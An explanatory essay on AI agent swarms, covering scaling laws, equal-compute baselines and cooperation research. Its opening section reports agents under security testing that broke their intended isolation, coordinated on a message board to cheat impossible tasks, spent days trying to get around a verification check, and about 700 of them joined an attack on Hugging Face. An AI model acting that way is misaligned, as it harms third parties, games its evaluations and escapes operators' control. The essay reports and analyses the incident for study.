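The most detailed public record of a large group of agents organising itself comes from an unintended incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to communicate. About 1,200 ended up on a shared message board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

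OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable, so many of the numbers are estimates.

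Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. At first they mostly asked one another for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over 1,000 messages. As the board grew, agents used more of their messages to share findings, and they formed projects with dozens or hundreds of members.

One agent became an important coordinator after noticing that too many others were duplicating work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing an action. These conventions did not always work, and some disagreements turned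 into open conflicts.

The coordinator was the designated successor of the agent that had started the board, and there were other leaders too. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* argues that agents became leaders almost purely because of the information they had come across and shared with the group. Copies of one model start with the same abilities, so information is one of the few things that can distinguish a leader from the rest.

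OpenAI had not placed these agents in a group, but it had trained its models in groups before. According to 许's translation, Brown suspects that the cooperative habits carried over from that training. If so, models may now cooperate whenever they meet other agents, whether or not their operators want them to.

METR gives a reason to think that the number of agents mattered here. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, so that the others could learn from the outcome. Coordinators appointed "recruiters" to find agents that had little to lose. An agent working alone can't do this, because if the experiment ruins its task, no other agent can use the result. The investigators conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

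The investigators also warn that it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The group did not find a general way to fool the test during the period studied, but it may not have needed one. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. They believed that a second check would disqualify any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so hundreds of them spent days on an impressive research effort to get around it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so a single agent that simply submitted its answer could have done better.

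### What a success can show without a control group

| Case | Number of agents | Time | Who chose the direction | Same task with fewer agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Researchers chose the problem and shared ideas between groups | Not reported |
| Euler without a force (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Researchers chose the problem | Not reported |
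| Euler with a force and two related results (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Not stated | About a month | The mathematicians | Not reported |
| Hugging Face incident | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | About five days | The agents | Many agents worked alone, but without a matched comparison |

The Navier–Stokes proof, which Lean has checked, shows that a group of 10,000 agents can produce a correct result of the highest difficulty, and that coordination problems at that size don't always prevent success. Showing that this is possible doesn't require a control group, because one success is enough.

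The proof doesn't show that the group outdid its members. OpenAI reported no runs with a single agent or with agents working in isolation, so none of the three baselines is available. Suppose OpenAI had run 100 separate teams of 100 agents, and each team had a 3% chance of finding the proof. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. To an outside observer, that success would look much like the success of one group of 10,000, even though the teams had not helped one another.

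The successful group had received insights from other groups, which is some evidence that the agents benefited from sharing ideas. OpenAI could learn more by using its 2.7 million messages to trace which agents contributed which ideas to the proof. Interaction probably mattered if the decisive steps combined findings from many agents. If one agent found most of the proof, the others may have contributed little more than extra attempts. Even a complete trace wouldn't rule out that a smaller group could have found the proof another way.

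Successes are also more likely to become public than failures. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize Problem and announced a solution to one. This doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems before they had finished. The agents used about 170 billion tokens on everything except Navier–Stokes, and the only result OpenAI described from that work is the Euler proof.

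One proof also doesn't bring the group close to the standard for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues set, which covers virtually all tasks. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, converts the run's 130 billion tokens into about 4,000 years of one person thinking full-time. The standard requires more than 300,000 expert-years of work within a year, about 75 times as much. The conversion is crude, because a token of a model's reasoning may represent more or less than the same amount of human thought. But the run took only four days, and a year at that pace would produce more than 300,000 years of thinking. A group of this size could therefore already be near the threshold for quantity, but it is unclear how much of its thinking is useful and whether the approach works outside mathematics.

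A proper comparison would give the same problem to groups of different sizes, several times each, because a single run may succeed by luck. A group of 1,000 agents would have to run for about 37 days to use as much computing power as the 88-hour run. Navier–Stokes is now a poor choice of problem, since OpenAI has published its proof and newer models may learn it in training. Researchers would need either a model from before September 2026, without access to later material, or a problem that is still unsolved.

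## How does performance grow with the number of agents?

OpenAI did not try groups of different sizes on Navier–Stokes, but researchers have compared them on easier tasks. Some hope to find a multi-agent scaling law, a formula that predicts a group's performance from the number of agents or the computing power they use. Developers already use similar laws to estimate how well a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. A multi-agent law would help an operator decide whether to start ten agents or 10,000.

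Extra agents can change how long a job takes, what it costs in total and how hard a problem the group can solve. Ten agents that each translate a tenth of a manual finish in about a tenth of the time, at about the same cost, but one agent could have done the same work. Ten agents that all attempt the same puzzle take as long as one and cost ten times as much, but they are more likely to solve it. A useful scaling law has to specify which of these it predicts and what stays fixed.

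In practice, using multiple agents to save time usually takes extra tokens. The multi-agent version of Anthropic's Claude Research saves time by working on subtasks in parallel, but it uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

### Independent attempts

The simplest group doesn't communicate at all. Suppose k copies of a model work separately on one problem, and a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, recognises a correct solution. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

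1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so 100 agents raise a 1% chance to about 63%. Each further agent adds less. Reaching 90% takes about 230 agents, and reaching 99% takes about 460.

Harder problems need proportionally more agents. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, the group needs a million agents for the same 63% chance. If the model can't solve the problem at all, p is zero and no number of copies will help. The formula overestimates the group's chance of success when the copies tend to make the same mistakes, because their attempts are then not independent.

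How the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) grows with the number of agents depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. For example, a test might have 20 problems that one attempt in ten solves, 20 that one in a hundred solves, 20 that one in a thousand solves, and so on. Each tenfold increase in agents, and therefore in cost, then lets the group solve about 20 more problems. This pattern is called logarithmic growth, and it occurs here even if the agents never get in one another's way.

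Without a checker, the group needs another way to choose an answer, and the usual one is a majority vote. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one and hurts when a wrong answer is. Take a test of yes-or-no questions on which a single agent is right 90% of the time for the easy half and 40% of the time for the hard half:

| Agents voting | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
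| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The best group size here is three agents. Beyond that, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to improve, while the group becomes increasingly certain of wrong answers to the hard ones. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the research on the number of agents as mixed and notes that the returns to extra model calls can rise and then fall.

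### When agents share one job

When agents divide a job, the parts that can't be divided limit how much faster they can finish. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours go to steps that must be done in sequence, such as making the plan and putting the pieces together. Ten agents need 5 + 95/10 = 14.5 hours. A hundred need about six hours, and a million still need slightly over five.

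Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses this as a formula. If s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence, N agents finish faster than one by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The speedup can't exceed 1/s, which is 20 in the example, however large N becomes. An agent that every piece of work has to pass through can easily become the sequential part. Cursor had this problem with an earlier swarm, according to The Decoder. An "integrator" agent resolved conflicts between the workers, but it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

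Amdahl's law assumes that coordination is free. Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, added a cost for keeping the parts of a system consistent with one another. Under Gunther's law, N agents get through this many times as much work per hour as one agent:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

The constant σ measures waiting, for example when several agents need to edit the same file. The constant κ measures the extra work of keeping the agents' changes consistent, and it multiplies N(N − 1) because each agent may need to find out what every other agent has changed. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with σ as the sequential share.

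Even a tiny κ eventually outweighs everything else. With σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001, values chosen only for illustration, the output compared with one agent is:

| Agents | Amdahl's law | Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 99 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| 300 | 43.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 8.3 |

Under Gunther's law, output peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ), here about 99 agents, and then falls, so a thousand agents get no more done than ten. A test with ten agents would give almost no warning of this decline, because the two laws predict nearly the same output at that size.

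Better organisation can raise the number of agents at which output peaks. If the agents write their decisions in shared documents instead of all messaging one another, κ might fall to a tenth of its value. Output would then peak at about 313 agents, with 38 times the output of one. The limit that Gunther's law places on group size therefore depends on σ and κ, which have to be measured for each system before the law can be applied.

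Both laws are about speed. A group may complete 25 times as many jobs per hour as one agent and still fail at the same jobs that agent fails at.

### The first measured curves

In 2024, two papers reported that performance grows steadily with the number of language-model agents. *More Agents Is All You Need* used a simple method, a majority vote among copies of a model given the same question, and measured accuracy with different numbers of copies. Fifteen copies of Llama2-13B did about as well as one copy of Llama2-70B, which has more than five times as many parameters. The computing power needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so the 15 small copies used nearly three times as much as the large one.

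*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) applied the method to mathematics with up to 25 agents. Larger groups solved more problems but remained weaker on questions altered to mislead them. The researchers generated 25 answers to each question and divided them into groups. They could form five separate groups of five but only one of 25, so the results for the largest size are the least certain.

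The agents in those experiments never communicated. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) tested MacNet, a network whose agents do communicate and in which work flows in one direction. An agent at each node produces or revises a piece of work, and a critic on each link tells the next agent what to improve. Agents pass on only the finished work, not the conversation behind it, so the amount of text an agent has to read grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically.

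The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of nodes, from 1 to 64. They describe the largest network as having more than a thousand agents because they also count the critics, one for each link between nodes, and 64 fully connected nodes have 2,016 links. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers averaged performance over four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, short programs, larger software projects and writing sentences from a list of concepts.

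Average quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, where n is the number of nodes:

quality = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α)))

Here δ is the starting level, γ is the total gain from adding agents, α marks the network size at which quality rises fastest, and β sets how steep the rise is. Most networks stopped improving at about a hundred agents, and the researchers suggest 16 nodes as a reasonable choice.

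Their explanation resembles the formula for repeated attempts. A single critic rarely raises an unusual problem, such as an obscure bug, but at least one of hundreds probably will. The number of critics in a fully linked network grows with the square of the number of nodes, which could explain why quality rises so quickly in the middle of the curve.

This "collaborative scaling law" is weaker than its name suggests. The curve has four adjustable constants, which differ for each arrangement of the agents, and it describes only seven network sizes. The average also hides large differences between tasks. On short programs, all six arrangements scored between 37% and 55% with networks of about four nodes, while a single agent that reasoned step by step scored 61%. Output also became 7.5 times longer as the network grew from one node to 16, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their measures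 favour longer output.

Later experiments with small groups found quite different curves:

| Experiment | How the agents worked | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|
| EMS | Voted on hard science questions, stopping once the majority was clear | From 9 to 13 agents, 29.9% more tokens for 1.52% more accuracy |
| WebArena-Lite | Voted on each step of a task on a website | Almost no gain from 10 to 20 votes |
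| Online-Mind2Web | Voted on each step of a task on a website | Success fell from 22.6% with one vote to 15.1% with 20 |
| Maestro | Discussed problems over several rounds | Gains levelled off at four agents, then declined slightly |

The first row comes from *EMS* (2026), where each increase in size raised accuracy, but by less each time. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports both web experiments. It suggests that votes for the right action on Online-Mind2Web were probably split between several wordings of it, so a wrong action could win. *Maestro* (2025) attributes the decline beyond four agents to redundant suggestions becoming distractions.

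### Ord's "Swarm Scaling"

In September 2026, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord wrote a short post, "Swarm Scaling", analysing swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model than the GPT-3.5 used in MacNet. Ord regards swarms as a new form of inference scaling, which improves a model's results by giving it more computing power while it works on a task.

In the main comparison, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 475*, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent. Because the four worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord concludes that speed is the most important reason to use a swarm.

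To generalise from this, Ord borrows the "stepping on toes" parameter, λ, from economists who study how much sooner a larger team finishes a job. N agents together make progress N^λ times as fast as one agent. Ten agents are therefore ten times as fast as one if λ is 1, and no faster than one if λ is 0. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for these swarms, which is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

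Time and cost both follow from λ. A swarm that is N^λ times as fast as one agent finishes the same job in 1/N^λ of the time. It has N agents running for that time, so it uses N^(1 − λ) times as many tokens:

| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Tokens, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Tokens, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
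| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |

The first row for λ = 0.5 matches the comparison that Clark quotes, while the row for 100 agents comes only from the formula. Ord points out that as a swarm grows, it falls further behind a single agent using the same number of tokens. At λ = 0.5, a swarm of 100 agents uses 100 agents' worth of tokens to do the work of ten.

Someone in a hurry may still find this worthwhile. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because it would make an intelligence explosion (AI designing better AI ever faster) less likely. According to Understanding AI, λ could rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate. Clark also thinks better coordination could bring greater returns than Ord observed.

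The formula could fail for larger groups even if it fits small ones well. Suppose we knew only that four agents work twice as fast as one. Ord's formula with λ = 0.5 fits this, but so does Amdahl's law if a third of the work must be done in sequence. For 100 agents, Ord's formula gives a tenfold speed-up and Amdahl's law gives less than threefold. We would have to measure larger groups to know which is more accurate.

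### Anthropic's curves for up to 100 agents

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that reports the model's test results) compares groups of up to 100 agents. Performance improved most between one agent and ten, and adding more agents helped much less. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

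We would expect this if the extra agents mainly save time. If Ord's range for λ also applied to this model, ten agents would need between six and ten hours to match what 100 agents did in two. They would also use fewer tokens, since they would run for at most 100 agent-hours, compared with 200 for the 100 agents.

The smaller groups caught up, which is evidence against the idea that 100 agents could solve problems that 10 could not. This evidence is limited because groups also stop improving when the test has no harder problems left. The distinction between speed and ability also matters less when there is a deadline. If a security team has two hours to find a flaw before an attacker does, it doesn't help that a smaller group would have found the flaw later.

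Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues more generally that extra agents are useful for speed but add much less to the difficulty of the problems a group can solve. He ranks possible growth curves by how quickly the returns diminish:

- With linear growth, twice as many agents produce twice the output.
- With a power law, output grows as the number of agents raised to some power below 1. Doubling the output takes 4 times as many agents if the power is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1.
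- With logarithmic growth, each multiplication of the number of agents adds the same fixed amount.
- With still flatter growth, each multiplication adds less than the one before, and the total may reach a ceiling.

Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams suggests that their performance on hard problems grows logarithmically or even more slowly. Ord's formula is a power law with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, but its λ converts a number of agents into an equivalent amount of work by a single agent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

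Ord's power law for work is compatible with logarithmic growth in test scores. Suppose one agent's score rises by 10 points whenever it gets ten times as many tokens. If λ = 0.6, ten times as many agents have the same effect as about four times as many tokens, which adds six points. The next tenfold increase in agents adds another six, so the score grows logarithmically. If the score flattens faster than that, either λ is falling as the group grows or the test is running out of problems that the model can solve.

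### Why there is no general law yet

The formulas in this section (repeated attempts, Amdahl's, Gunther's and Ord's) all have constants that must be measured and that change with how the agents work. If one swarm has a lower exponent than another, the reason may be differences in the task, the method of checking answers or the organisation of the agents.

**Organisation** matters even when the number of agents stays the same. In the MacNet experiments with about four nodes, average quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.65 depending on how the agents were linked. A single agent that reasoned step by step scored 0.58, higher than one of these arrangements. Random links scored highest and took about half as long as linking every agent to every other. Cursor's redesigned swarm also did much better than its old one with the same models, so a curve measured on the old swarm would have predicted the new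 one's performance badly.

If one agent in a hundred finds the right answer, a group that votes will almost certainly reject it, but a group with a reliable checker can use it. Anthropic included a form of checking in a security experiment in which 45 coordinating agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was both new and valid. A scaling curve should exclude repeats, because a hundred agents that all report the same flaw have found only one. The experiment compared two ways of working rather than different numbers of agents.

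Understanding AI also describes a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams of agents helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. Agents can then abandon a bad approach early and hand over only work that passes the checks.

Task structure is perhaps the hardest thing to fit into a general formula. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) tries to predict how a swarm will scale by simulating this structure. In these simulations, a task is a network of steps, and agents can start a step only when the steps it depends on are complete. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. A step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as one in the first layer.

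Chai based the networks on two real searches from AI research for better training recipes, one for language models and one for image generators. Each step in the simulation is a variation on an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several. About five in six variations near the start improve on the recipe they came from, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer.

With these settings, a chain of steps from the first layer to the last takes about 94 units of time, and all the steps together take roughly 3,000. Adding agents can therefore make the whole task at most about 32 times faster than it is with one agent. This limit would be higher for a task of the same size with fewer layers, even with the same agents and organisation.

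Chai scores each run by the share of steps the agents complete and by the value of the best recipe they find. A swarm can do well on the first measure by spreading out over the many steps in the upper and middle layers. But in the two real searches, the best recipe was 94% and 92% of the way down the network, so even a very large swarm would have had to work through nearly all the layers, one after another, before finding it.

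## Does a team beat one agent given the same compute?

A larger group of agents usually uses more computing power, so a better result may come from the extra computing rather than from the agents working together. An equal-compute baseline tests this by giving one agent as much computing power as the whole team used. If that agent does just as well, the team has saved time but achieved nothing that one agent could not achieve by running longer. Coordination would then be one way of using computing power, not a separate route to superintelligence.

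Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) illustrates the problem. In this system, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divides a research question among agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which search the web in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. For example, the team could identify the board members of all the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time.

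The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a different test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

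One agent with four times the tokens might still not have matched the team. Its context window held 200,000 tokens, so it might have had no room to use them. But Anthropic reported no such run, so we can't say how much of the 90.2% came from teamwork.

Newer work on programming has the same limitation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents a working program without its source code and asked them to write one that behaves the same way. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did better than one agent but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers chose not to match budgets and instead studied where additional spending would help most.

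### An experiment with fixed budgets

Researchers at Google and MIT did try to hold the budget fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first reported on 180 configurations, each of which combined one model, one way of organising the agents and one test. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260, because the researchers added two programming tests to the original four. They compared five arrangements:

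- Single: one agent does everything and keeps the whole history of the task.
- Independent: several agents work in parallel without communicating. A final step joins their outputs but doesn't compare them or take a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator hands out the work and reviews what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

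The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. Each attempt had an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, which a team's members shared. A single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

The budgets may not have been equal in practice. Centralised teams solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but only about a third as many per thousand tokens, so they must have used more tokens. Perhaps the limit covered reasoning but not messages. If so, the teams had extra compute, which could explain some of their gains and makes their losses more convincing.

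### Parallel and sequential tasks

The results varied greatly between tests. The table shows the single agent's average score and the percentage by which each kind of team raised or lowered it.

| Test | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% | – |
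| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but this average hides one large gain and one large loss.

The financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can read news and regulatory decisions while others study company filings and assess the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combines the findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn, and it explored each less thoroughly within the same budget.

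PlanCraft tasks have a few steps that depend on one another. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into position and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and another to do the crafting. Only the crafting needed an agent, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory. The agents' messages to one another used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

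Finance-Agent and PlanCraft differ in how much of the work agents can do at the same time. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast in results, because Kim and colleagues rate the two tests as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same divide can exist within a single project. In one test by Samway and colleagues, a team whose lead agent delegated only the planning did as well as one whose lead agent also delegated coding and testing, and it cost half as much. Planners can investigate different parts of the original program at once, but extra coders split the new program into more files, which the lead agent then has to fit together. In another test, where the agents received an outline of the program in advance, delegating the coding helped most.

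### The 45% threshold

The best-known result of the experiment is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to all 260 configurations. In that formula, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero when b is about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of roughly 45%. Above that, agents have less left to gain from one another, but they still pay the full cost of coordinating.

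On the two programming tests, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test (94%). Each test had only 20 tasks, so the individual scores are imprecise. The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than single agents that already solved 63% of the Workbench tasks, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, even though the single agents solved only 34% of its tasks.

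The statistical support is weaker than the researchers suggest. Many configurations share a test, so they are not independent evidence. After allowing for this, the term that produces the threshold (−0.236) is no longer statistically significant. The term that remains significant shows only that all arrangements tend to score higher on tests where a single agent scores higher. With six tests, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from that of sequential work. For example, Finance-Agent combines a low starting score with parallel work, while PlanCraft combines a fairly high one with sequential work.

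Kim and colleagues now call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. Teams may still be useful for capable models, because a model that solves 80% of one set of problems may solve only 5% of a harder set, which puts it back below the threshold. The problems that matter most for superintelligence are ones a single agent almost never solves.

### Errors and predictions

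Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the paper's first version for Google's research blog, report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents fail at 17 times as many tasks as a single agent, because single agents already failed at more than half.

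According to the expanded version, these figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. A more ordinary measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent agents failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

The ranking of the arrangements is still plausible, since an orchestrator that reviews its workers' results can catch mistakes. In 8.3% of cases, centralised teams overlooked facts they had already established, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most trouble coordinating, with misunderstandings or conflicts over tasks in 12.4% of cases.

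The researchers also used their formula to predict results it had not been fitted to. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of how the agents coordinate. In the first version, it explained 51% of the variation in performance. With the two extra tests, this fell to 37%, or 41% with a measure of ability based on the tests themselves. A simpler formula using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so measuring coordination added very little.

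The full formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the configurations held back for checking, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. The first version claimed great success at predicting scores on a kind of task the formula had never seen, but the expanded version says this remains difficult, so the 87% applies to familiar kinds of task.

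### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited only the tokens that models spend on reasoning. They used questions that require a chain of several facts, such as where a film's director was born. They tested four models and five kinds of team, including debates and groups whose members each handled one step, with budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

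With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the team. Teams were ahead only at 100 tokens, where hardly any reasoning took place. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. With that model, debate scored highest on the harder set of questions at five of the six budgets, though its lead was often within the margin of error.

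Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the documents it summarises. An ideal agent with all the documents should therefore do at least as well as one that gets only messages.

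Real agents may use a long or confusing context badly, so the researchers tested the effect of corrupting the text. With 30% of the tokens replaced at random, the single agent stayed ahead of a team that worked step by step. At 70%, the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much work it takes to find an answer. The statement of a mathematical problem may contain all the information needed to solve it, yet solving it may take years of thought. A team could help by doing more of the thinking, even though its messages add no information in this sense.

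Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for agents that do household tasks in a text simulation, in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. They gave a single agent and a team of planner, worker and critic the same number of model calls to improve their prompts. The team then succeeded at 76.9% of tasks and the single agent at 75.4%, a difference well within chance, although the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. This is minor evidence because it comes from one small model.

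### Longer tasks and larger teams

All of these tasks were short. A budget of 4,800 tokens fits easily in one context window, whereas the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced an average of 13 million tokens each. Most of Kim and colleagues' teams also had four or fewer members. Perhaps teams would win if they had more members or if the work were too long for one agent.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that teams can beat agents working alone given the same compute. The researchers gave agents 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes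 on a forum and had no leader. In both cases they kept only the best solution.

The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the mathematical proof, they scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the agents working alone. Only about ten teams attempted each task, so this comparison depends heavily on the best one. The teams won on 11 tasks with half the budget, where the researchers could average over many selections of five teams.

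A little statistics explains how ten attempts can beat a hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. On one task, which involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are

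100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

10 teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams make fewer attempts, but each attempt is so much better that they still outperform the single agent. Their measured advantage was 17%, somewhat more than this calculation predicts.

Instead of making repeated attempts, a single agent can use extra compute by working for longer. Wang and colleagues tested this on the network task, where doubling the time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. A team of two agents, each working for six hours, scored about five points more. This is the closest match to the equal-compute baseline, but it covers only one task.

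Newer work has therefore partly answered the objection about short tasks by showing that teams can beat single agents at equal cost when the work takes hours and a program can recognise the best result. It is less clear that full context windows held the single agents back. When Moonshot let a single agent clear its history, the agent closed most of the gap with Moonshot's swarm on hard research questions, so better memory management might also help single agents on the hours-long tasks.

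The objection about small teams is weaker. Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100 on four tasks, and it scored below the ten teams of ten on all of them. On two tasks it also scored below the 100 agents working alone. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. However, each large team size was run only one to five times, and the forum's index left out older posts that an agent had already read, so a better forum might have changed the result.

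The results also conflict on whether a team benefits from a leader. Kim and colleagues found their largest gain when an orchestrator led a team on financial questions. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the forum with an orchestrator made teams do worse than agents working alone in all three tasks for which they report a comparison. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share discoveries only through it. Someone has to combine the parts of a financial report, whereas any agent can improve the result in Wang and colleagues' tasks by finding a better solution.

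### Models that cooperate badly

Another objection is that these experiments test models not trained to work together, so they may understate what teams can do. There is good evidence that ordinary models cooperate badly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, and small rewards for sharing helped those that could cooperate but didn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

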